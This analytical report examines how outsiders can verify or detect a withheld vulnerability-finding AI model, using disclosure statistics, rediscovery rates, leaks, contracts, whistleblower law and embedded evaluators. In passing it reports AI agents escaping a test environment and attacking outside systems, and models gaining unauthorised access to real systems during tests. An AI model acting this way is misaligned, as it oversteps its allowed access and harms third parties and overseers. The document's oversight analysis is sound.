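Another laboratory could confirm that the enzymes work as described, but that would not resolve such a dispute, which is about who found the result first and what information the model already had. Dated laboratory notes could show that the university group had the result earlier. Showing that the model relied on it would require knowing exactly what the group shared and whether that information reached the version that did the developer's work. Only comparing the group's findings with the developer's claim could reveal whether the model also added something.

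The HAWK paper contains a real, though milder, example. Straznickas and Weis thank HAWK's designers for feedback on how to credit parts of the attack, and add that AI-assisted work makes proper attribution harder. A model trained on most of the published literature can combine other people's ideas without showing where each came from. Here the designers recognised the ideas because they knew the field, and Anthropic consulted them before publication.

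The table shows what outsiders can establish from each kind of output.

| Output | Correctness | Novelty | Authorship | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | Strong, once outsiders can reproduce it | Fairly strong, if nobody finds an earlier report | Weak without full logs | Developer's figure |
| Cipher attack that runs | Very strong, if the code is public | Strong, after specialists compare it with earlier attacks | Weak without full logs | Developer's figure |
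| Cipher attack too large to run | Depends on expert review | Strong, after the same comparison | Better for AES, where Anthropic published some reasoning | Developer's figure |
| Proof checked in Lean | Very strong for the formal statement | Strong for a well-known open problem | Weak without full logs | Developer's figure |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Depends on expert review | Strong for a well-known open problem | Weak without full logs | Developer's figure |
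| Laboratory discovery | Strong, after others repeat the experiment | Weak if others were already studying it privately | Weak without full logs | Developer's figure |

A developer could improve the evidence on authorship and cost by publishing its prompts, complete logs and a list of every problem it tried. Doing so would be much less risky for mathematics than for unpatched software.

Even then, the evidence would concern a different ability from the one that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. The HAWK attack is strong evidence that the model can do original cryptanalysis, but much weaker evidence that it can break into a well-defended computer. AISLE's tests of small models showed that success on one security task can be a poor predictor of success on another, and any two of those tasks were more alike than finding a symmetry in a lattice and writing a browser exploit.

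## Could outsiders detect a capability that nobody announced?

Anthropic told outsiders which model to look for, who had access to it and when that access began. Another company or a government could build an equally capable model without announcing it. Outsiders' chances of noticing would depend mainly on what the owner did with the flaws the model found. If the owner reported thousands of them, the number of disclosures would probably rise visibly, although outsiders might not be able to tell why. The public might see nothing for years if the owner instead kept the flaws secret and used them to break into other people's computers.

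### What a silent owner leaves behind

The owner of a withheld model can report flaws anonymously by using a pseudonym, going through an intermediary or asking the vendor not to credit it. The vendor still releases a patch and often an advisory, so the flaw becomes public without the owner's name. Most CVE records in 2026 name no finder, so another uncredited record is little evidence of a withheld model. Similar reports reaching several projects in the same weeks would be more suspicious, but only the maintainers see the reports.

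A software company might instead use a secret model only on its own products. Its patches and any vulnerability records it issued would be visible. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of such records never grew by more than 1.3 times in a year between 2019 and 2025, then rose steeply in 2026. They suggest that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far. With so many vendors fixing more flaws at once, a vendor with a secret model would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

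Some of these fixes never appear in the record. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports suggestions from people at Cisco, Apple and OpenSSL that flaws found internally might go unrecorded. A company can also repair an online service without telling anyone. Outsiders can still compare successive versions of a program, or notice that bug hunters now find far fewer flaws in it. But a good security team with public tools could produce the same signs.

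If a model's owner keeps the flaws it finds to use in attacks, it won't tell the software's maintainers, so there will be no patch or CVE record. Epoch AI notes that its counts leave out flaws that someone found but didn't disclose. Outsiders learn of these flaws only if somebody notices an attack and works out how the attacker got in. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and that average can't include attacks nobody ever noticed. An owner can lower the risk of discovery by using each flaw against only a few targets. Even if investigators recover an exploit, it may not show whether a person or a model found the flaw.

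Accidents can also expose a capability. In July 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment, then attacked several systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. An owner that contained its model properly would avoid such an accident.

### How large must a rise be before anyone can see it?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that vendors publish an average of 400 serious vulnerabilities a month, with a standard deviation of 60, and that the monthly totals follow a bell curve. About two-thirds of the monthly totals would then fall between 340 and 460.

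If a secret model adds 50 reports in one month, the expected total rises from 400 to 450, which is 0.8 standard deviations above the average. About one ordinary month in five is at least that high. If the model adds 1,100 reports, the expected total is 1,500, or 18 standard deviations above the average. Chance can't explain that, but something other than a new model might, such as an issuer cataloguing a large batch of old flaws.

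An analyst could decide to investigate any month with more than 520 reports, two standard deviations above the average. Ordinary months would cause a false alarm about once every four years. But if a month had 50 extra reports, the analyst would miss them 88% of the time.

An increase in reports becomes easier to detect the longer it lasts. Averaging over twelve months lowers the standard deviation from 60 to about 17 (60 divided by the square root of 12), so an extra 50 reports a month is nearly three standard deviations above normal. This assumes that the normal level stays the same. A little more ordinary bug-hunting could also add 50 reports a month, an increase of 12.5%. The steep rise in CVE records in 2026, which had many causes, has also left analysts without a stable baseline.

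An owner can hide more by spreading out its reports. Suppose it has found 1,100 flaws in the products of 20 vendors, each of which normally publishes 20 vulnerabilities a month with a standard deviation of about 13. Reporting all the flaws at once would add 55 to each vendor's total, and every vendor would notice. Reporting them over 22 months would add only 2.5 a month to each. The combined total would still rise by 50 a month, so someone who added up all the vendors' figures for a year or more might detect the increase.

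Checking each vendor separately works better when the extra reports are concentrated. If all 50 extra reports in a month concern one vendor, its total rises by nearly four standard deviations, from 20 to 70, while the combined total looks normal. But an analyst who applies the two-standard-deviation rule to 20 separate vendors will get at least one false alarm in about 37% of ordinary months.

Spreading reports over two years also has a cost for the owner, because other people may find and report the flaws first.

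### When two finders reach the same flaw

Rediscovery means that two parties independently find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, to measure how often this happened. They found that more than one party had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
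| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

They counted reports from two parties who used the same tool, since attackers can use that tool too, but excluded repeated reports from one party. Their first version had included some of these repeats, mostly duplicates from Google's own testing system. Removing them lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

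The method also misses many rediscoveries. Once a patch is out, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, and projects may not record duplicate reports. For example, two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

The research institute RAND published a much lower figure the same year. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes 207 exploits from a private research group that RAND called BUSBY and treated as a stand-in for a government. RAND checked at regular intervals what share of the group's secret flaws other people had found and made public. The median share was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.7% over a year. Over all 14 years of data, the share was 40%.

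The rates differ mainly because the studies looked at different flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to vendors, in popular software that many bug hunters searched. BUSBY's group looked for flaws it could exploit, which may have been harder for others to find. Severity seems to matter too. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that the most severe flaws it handled had duplicates 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

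The studies also defined a match differently. Herr and colleagues counted a match whenever any two parties reported the same flaw. RAND counted one only when a flaw in BUSBY's private collection became public, so it would miss a match between two governments that both kept the flaw secret. Ablon says comparing several private collections would be ideal. RAND's data are also thin. Herr and colleagues estimate that it had accurate dates for only about 127 of the flaws.

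RAND's rate is the better guide to an owner that keeps flaws to use them, but it may be too low. RAND estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the figure closer to one year in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. At RAND's rate, if an owner had 100 secret flaws, others would find and report about six in the first year. The advisories would credit whoever reported the flaws and give no sign that the owner already had them.

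### Colliding reports in 2026

Maintainers now describe much more frequent collisions, although nobody has repeated the 2017 studies with 2026 data. The Linux kernel developer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on a public security mailing list, that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of Red Hat said in the same discussion that independent groups using language models had reported the same flaws while those flaws were still secret.

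The only recent rate comes from Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, who estimated that people reported "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. This is well above the rates from 2017, but it is one developer's impression and may include less severe bugs, which are more likely to be found by more than one person. Bagnall added that the invalid reports all seemed to be invalid in different ways. If that holds elsewhere, two independent reports of the same flaw are good evidence that it is real.

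Another contributor, ROI AI (2026), had sent about a dozen reports to one major project without anyone calling any of them a duplicate. If a third of flaws had a second finder, twelve reports would include no duplicates less than 1% of the time. At the 12.7% rate from 2017, this would happen about 20% of the time. The project may have had fewer collisions than Samba, or its maintainers may not have checked all the reports yet.

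A collision can be dangerous. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The attacker may have found the flaw independently or learned of it from one of the others.

A rising rediscovery rate suggests that more people are searching the same code, that their tools are finding similar flaws, or that fewer easy flaws are left. It is weak evidence of a secret model, because public models can also cause it and an owner that keeps the flaws it finds secret never files a duplicate report. But it does make those flaws harder to keep secret, since others are more likely to find and disclose them.

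Bachmeyer (2026) argues that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public language model as already public, because they can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. Bagnall objects that attackers can use models to turn a patch into an exploit, so it helps if every supplier of the software releases the fix at the same time.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

The overlap between the flaws that two finders discover can also give an estimate of how many flaws a program contains. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains the method, capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of frogs in a pond, they catch some, mark them and let them go. If a tenth of a later catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

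Suppose one finder has 100 flaws, another has 80, and 8 are on both lists. The second finder's list contains 8 of the first finder's 100 flaws, or 8%. If it also contains 8% of all the findable flaws, there are 80 / 0.08 = 1,000 of them. In general, with n₁ and n₂ flaws on the two lists and m in common, the estimate is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 100 × 80 / 8 = 1,000

Geer recommends a small correction, which lowers this estimate to 908. The uncertainty is much larger than the correction, because the overlap of 8 could easily have been 4 or 15 by chance. A 95% interval is roughly 500 to 2,300 flaws.

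The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some are easier than others, and both finders are likely to find those. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones. The first finder has 50 of each kind and the second has 40 of each. On average, they would share 20 easy flaws (50 × 40 / 100) and about 2 hard ones (50 × 40 / 900). With an overlap of 22, the formula gives about 360 flaws instead of the true 1,000.

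Shared tools have a similar effect. Two teams that give the same model the same instructions tend to find the same flaws, even if the program has thousands of others. If the overlap rose from 8 to 40 for this reason, the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 200. If the teams instead search different parts of the program, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high.

Geer describes a partial remedy in which flaws are sorted by difficulty and the size of each group is estimated separately. In the example, this would give the correct totals of 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones. But someone would have to judge each flaw's difficulty correctly, and an overlap of two hard flaws is too small for a reliable estimate.

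Capture-recapture also estimates the total number of flaws rather than a model's ability to find them. If the second finder had a much better model and found 800 flaws instead of 80, we would expect 80 of them to be among the first finder's 100, and the estimate would still be 100 × 800 / 80 = 1,000. The estimate also excludes any flaws that a secret model can find but neither public finder could.

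### Microsoft's unexplained patches of March 2017

Outsiders once had several public clues about a secret collection of flaws, but seem to have understood them only after a leak. On 7 January 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of some of the hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Russo notes that the group had shown only screenshots of codenamed files, with no code or details of the flaw that later became famous.

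In February 2017, Microsoft cancelled its monthly patches, citing a last-minute issue. On 14 March, it released bulletin MS17-010, which fixed six flaws in Windows. Computerworld observed that Microsoft rarely left out the finder's name, and that six uncredited flaws in one bulletin would be very unusual. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw that MS17-010 had fixed. The WannaCry worm, which used the same flaw, began spreading the following month.

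There is little sign that outsiders had made the connection before the leak. Ars Technica's *Mysterious Microsoft patch killed 0-days released by NSA-leaking Shadow Brokers* says that Ars and other news outlets first reported the exploits as working zero-days. A security commentator quoted by Fortune (2017) said one reason was that researchers had tested the exploits on machines without the March patches, because nothing indicated that Microsoft had fixed these flaws.

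On the day of the leak, the blog emptywheel (2017) pointed out that the NSA had had at least 96 days to warn Microsoft. The blog quoted Microsoft as saying that only reporters had contacted the company about the leaked material. After Microsoft published a list matching the exploits' codenames to its patches, the blog added that the NSA apparently had warned the company.

Wccftech's *The NSA Effect* suggested another explanation, that Microsoft might have bought the exploits itself. According to Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017), Microsoft said it might omit a credit if an employee had reported the flaw or the finder had asked not to be named. A bulletin without a credit could therefore mean that either a government agency or an ordinary employee had reported the flaw. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To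 Microsoft* later reported that the NSA had been the source.

The missing names, the cancelled patches and the auction were all public by mid-March, but each had many possible harmless explanations. The leak gave outsiders the exploits themselves, which they could match to the patches, but it didn't show how large the NSA's collection was. Herr and colleagues count five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, only one of which had already been found by someone else and patched. They warn against treating this as a 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody outside knew what share of the NSA's flaws had leaked.

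A missing credit would be an even weaker clue in many vendors' disclosures today. Six uncredited flaws would stand out at Apple, which nearly always names a finder, but not at Oracle, which seldom does.

### What an absence of visible effects can rule out

If disclosures stay flat for a year, outsiders can be fairly confident that nobody reported thousands of additional serious flaws to vendors that publish their fixes. They can be less confident about the last few months, because maintainers often have 90 days or more to prepare a patch. They can't rule out that someone reported fewer flaws or reported them more slowly, or that a company quietly repaired its own services.

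A flat year does almost nothing to rule out a secret model whose owner keeps the flaws it finds secret. Suppose an analyst gives equal probability to three possibilities: no secret model exists, one exists and its owner reports flaws in bulk, or one exists and its owner keeps them secret. Suppose the chance of a flat year is 5% if the owner reports in bulk and 95% in each of the other cases. These numbers are again invented. After a flat year, the probability of a bulk reporter falls from 33% to under 3%, and the probability of an owner that keeps flaws secret rises from 33% to 49%. The analyst still thinks it about as likely as not that some secret model exists.

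The lack of a visible rise in attacks is also ambiguous. Lbath and colleagues say defenders may be keeping up with more findings, or attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. They say the records don't show which explanation is right. The records also don't show whether someone has a collection of working exploits they haven't used yet.

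## How far can leaks, contracts and non-disclosure agreements be relied on?

The people who build or use a withheld model know much that patches and advisories don't reveal, such as how often the model failed. Some of that knowledge reaches the public by accident and some with the developer's permission. But a developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous also has to keep it within the chosen group, and this can conflict with informing the public. A strict confidentiality agreement may protect the model but also stop anyone from checking the developer's claims about it. Even when a leak tells the public something true, it may also show that the developer is bad at keeping secrets.

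### The leak of March 2026

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had mistakenly left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store. Fortune reported this on 26 March 2026, twelve days before the model's official announcement, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The store held close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog. Two outside security researchers reviewed the material, and Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it.

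The draft described a fully trained model that was larger and more expensive than Anthropic's Opus models and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also set out a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed that early customers were testing a new model and called it "a step change", but claimed only "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity.

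The draft and the confirmation showed that the model existed and roughly what Anthropic meant to say about it, but not that the model was far ahead of its rivals. The draft was Anthropic's own publicity, and leaking it added no outside check. A leaked log of test runs, including failures, would have been much better evidence. Later tests, such as ExploitGym, partly supported the claim.

The draft is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions, since it shows that the company planned a restricted release before the public knew of the model. Anthropic also wrote in the draft that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, so it may have had a commercial reason to withhold the model as well as the safety reason it stressed in April.

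The other leaked files make it less likely that Anthropic leaked the draft on purpose. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its publishing system. The draft also looks like ordinary unfinished work, since it existed in two versions that differed only in the model's name, "Mythos" or "Capybara" (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026).

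Five days after the first report, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool Claude Code, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Neither accident exposed the model. They are only weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards it, because a company would normally protect its best model more closely than a blog draft.

### Reports of unauthorised access

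After the announcement, Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company said it had so far found no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's original report that a handful of people had used the model since the day of the announcement and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic's statements confirmed the investigation but not these details.

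David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even small individual risks add up across that many people. If 3,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing it on in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26%. If each person's chance were 1 in 2,000, it would be about 78%. Every new organisation in the programme adds to the risk.

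Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but he gave no evidence. A small group's access would show that a determined outsider could get in, but it would not show that any particular government had.

A developer can cut off someone using a model on its servers, but it can't recall a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The reports were about use of the model and did not claim that anyone had copied its weights.

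Accounts from unauthorised users are weak evidence of what a model can do, even if the users did have access to it. They have good reason to stay anonymous, and outsiders can't easily confirm which model produced their results.

### What Glasswing partners agreed to

Anthropic has not published its agreements with the members of Project Glasswing, so the known terms come from its statements and news reports. Partners may use Mythos Preview for defensive security work. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, the Wall Street Journal reported that users first had to sign confidentiality agreements that prevented them from sharing findings.

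Anthropic told Reuters that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA", but that the agreements included confidentiality protections because partners had asked for them (Babu, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). The partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and they worried that attackers would target them. The two statements are compatible, because a confidentiality clause in a larger agreement can bind a company as firmly as a separate NDA.

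In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement, and that they could share findings, advice, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public. Partners still had to follow responsible disclosure norms, which limited when they could publish the details of an unpatched flaw.

Several important terms are not public, including how Anthropic would detect that a partner had misused the model or shared its access, whether Anthropic may audit partners' systems, what penalties a breach carries, and who would pay for the damage. Outsiders also don't know whether a partner may publish a test in which Mythos Preview does worse than a competitor's model.

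A signed contract doesn't show who is using the model. Daniel Stenberg of curl, for example, signed one but still had to rely on someone else's access. This arrangement helped the public, because he could describe the results in detail.

### How much is partners' testimony worth?

Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits would come to at most about $2 million each if divided equally among the first 50 or so organisations. That would hardly influence Microsoft, but it could matter a great deal to a small open-source project. Access to the model may be a stronger incentive, because a company that depends on an unreleased model has a reason not to annoy its only supplier, even if the supplier never threatens to cut it off.

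Partners have other interests too. A security company can attract customers by saying that it uses the most powerful model available. A software vendor's admission that its products contained hundreds of serious flaws is more credible than general praise, because it may embarrass the vendor.

Anthropic relied heavily on partners' testimony in its update of 22 May. It wrote that several partners had reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast. With about 50 partners, "several" could mean only a tenth of them. Partners who saw little improvement would have less reason to say so, and Anthropic would have less reason to publish it. The update also described a bank that stopped a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million with the model's help. Anthropic did not name the bank, so outsiders can't ask whether a public model or ordinary checks would have done the same.

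The security company XBOW reported a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own test of attacks on websites. This is more specific evidence because it compares the model with others on a defined task, but a full account of the test would be more useful than the quotation.

Outsiders can check some of the other statements against public records. The update said that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual. Anyone can count the patches, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws the model found. The update also said that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before, but it didn't say that Oracle had used Mythos Preview.

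A customer's actions can reveal more than its statements. According to Babu, the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government while racing to end its reliance on Anthropic. A customer that wants to leave has little reason to flatter its supplier, so the Pentagon's continued use suggests that the model was useful. But continued use doesn't show how much better the model was than the alternatives, and it may partly reflect the long time that large organisations often take to change suppliers.

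Before May, confidentiality could explain a partner's silence. Now that partners may publish, a long silence about false alarms and costs is slightly stronger evidence of a problem. It is still weak evidence, because companies seldom publish such figures about their own security work.

### What happened with GPT-2

A commenter on the Schneier on Security essay called the danger of Mythos "pure marketing hype" and compared it to OpenAI's claim about GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company released the smallest version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the largest on 5 November.

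OpenAI gave early access to researchers at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin so they could study the risks. It also published a template legal agreement for such partnerships, so outsiders had a better idea of the terms than they have with Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Cornell, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of articles generated by different versions of GPT-2. The full model, which OpenAI was still withholding in the autumn, scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. By this measure, its text was barely more convincing than text anyone could already generate. Researchers at Middlebury, another partner, found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies.

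OpenAI's agreements could not stop others from building similar models. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own full-sized version, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing. This was about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before it released the full model.

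When OpenAI released the full model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The danger may have been exaggerated, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The staged release had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which of these explains the lack of strong evidence.

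The comparison with Mythos Preview has limits. OpenAI was predicting how people would use convincing text, while Anthropic could point to working exploits. Even if OpenAI's 2019 warning was a false alarm, that would be little evidence about whether a different company's claim in 2026 was true. GPT-2 is more useful as a lesson about verification. Within nine months, anyone could download the full model and test OpenAI's claims, while Anthropic has followed Mythos Preview with public models that block most cybersecurity work.

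### What contracts can and cannot do

A contract can require a partner to limit access to named staff, keep records, allow inspections and report a breach quickly. If the partner breaks the agreement, the developer can end its access and sue for damages, and a court may order the partner to stop.

How well a penalty deters a breach depends on the chance of being caught. If a partner would owe $1 million but thinks it has only a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost is $100,000, and a partner that could gain more than that would still be tempted. Logs of who used the model, and from where, make a breach easier to trace, so they can deter breaches more than a larger penalty that nobody expects to pay.

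Damages for breaking a non-disclosure agreement can't make the information secret again. An engineer at a partner company who learns of a serious flaw will still know about it after changing jobs. Knowledge of a vulnerability loses most of its value to attackers once users install the patch, so the agreement may only have to work for a few months. No equivalent of a patch would reduce the value of a leaked copy of the model's weights.

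A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. US trade-secret law reaches somewhat further, because a developer can sue an outsider who obtained a secret knowing that someone had broken a duty to protect it. But the law expressly allows independent discovery, so neither contract nor trade-secret law can stop a rival from training an equally capable model without stolen information. For example, no Glasswing agreement could have prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5.

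### What whistleblowers may reveal

Non-disclosure agreements can also hide a developer's mistakes. In 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from these terms.

Several laws limit non-disclosure agreements. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It covers employees of partner companies as well as the developer's own staff. However, it refers to liability under trade-secret law, so its effect on a claim for breach of contract is less clear. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, also forbids companies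 to use confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it. An employee could therefore report a company that had misled investors about a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these employees from reporting violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

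The act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This wording might protect a safety employee who knew that a company had hidden a model's danger or seriously exaggerated it. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it doesn't cover every inflated benchmark score. It also doesn't protect a partner's employees.

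The California law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not give employees a general right to go to the press, so the public may learn nothing unless officials act.

European rules are broader in some respects. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and companies can't remove its protections by contract. It also allows public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public faces imminent danger. As in the US, the report must concern something unlawful or dangerous, so an engineer who merely thinks that Mythos Preview is overrated would get little help from any of these laws.

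### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can instead let outsiders see unpublished material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this in a limited way before any company promised wider access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

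In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

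The table compares four of the arrangements. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the terms given by Apollo Research.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
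|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
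| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one used only inside OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

The last restriction matters most for withheld models. Transluce may study a model that the public can't use, but the public will see results only for models that OpenAI has released. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, which may help the committee supervise the company. Outsiders won't have that report to help them judge a claim about an unreleased model.

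A redacted report can still be useful. METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can say how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Readers would then know that some evidence was missing and roughly how much it mattered. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

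Payment is another possible source of bias. Transluce says that neither it nor its staff takes payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR has long said that it doesn't take payment from AI developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Goodfire, the fourth organisation at OpenAI, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

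Unpaid evaluators can still depend on the developer, because it chooses them and can decline to invite them back. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. A company has legitimate reasons to screen people who will see its secrets, but it could use the same power to avoid its toughest critics.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships. The critics are right about the limited access, since Transluce itself says that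 its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Reviewers with more access also need time to use it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. This account comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI.

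Preparing for outside scrutiny has already produced one useful disclosure. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search had missed some records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might have found it anyway, but the outside request appears to have led to its discovery sooner.

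### Voluntary and compulsory audits

These programmes also relate to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz accepts that they may satisfy the accord but argues they fall short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

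The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dislikes an auditor's questions can therefore narrow the next assessment or end the arrangement. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should make them harder for developers to refuse. Until then, outsiders depend largely on what each company agrees to show.

An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic could answer many of the questions that the April announcement left open. It could read the log of the FreeBSD run, count the failed searches and check which findings came from Mythos Preview, without needing to see the model's architecture or publish the details of any unpatched flaw. But the assignments announced so far concern broader risks and safety practices, not the April claims specifically.
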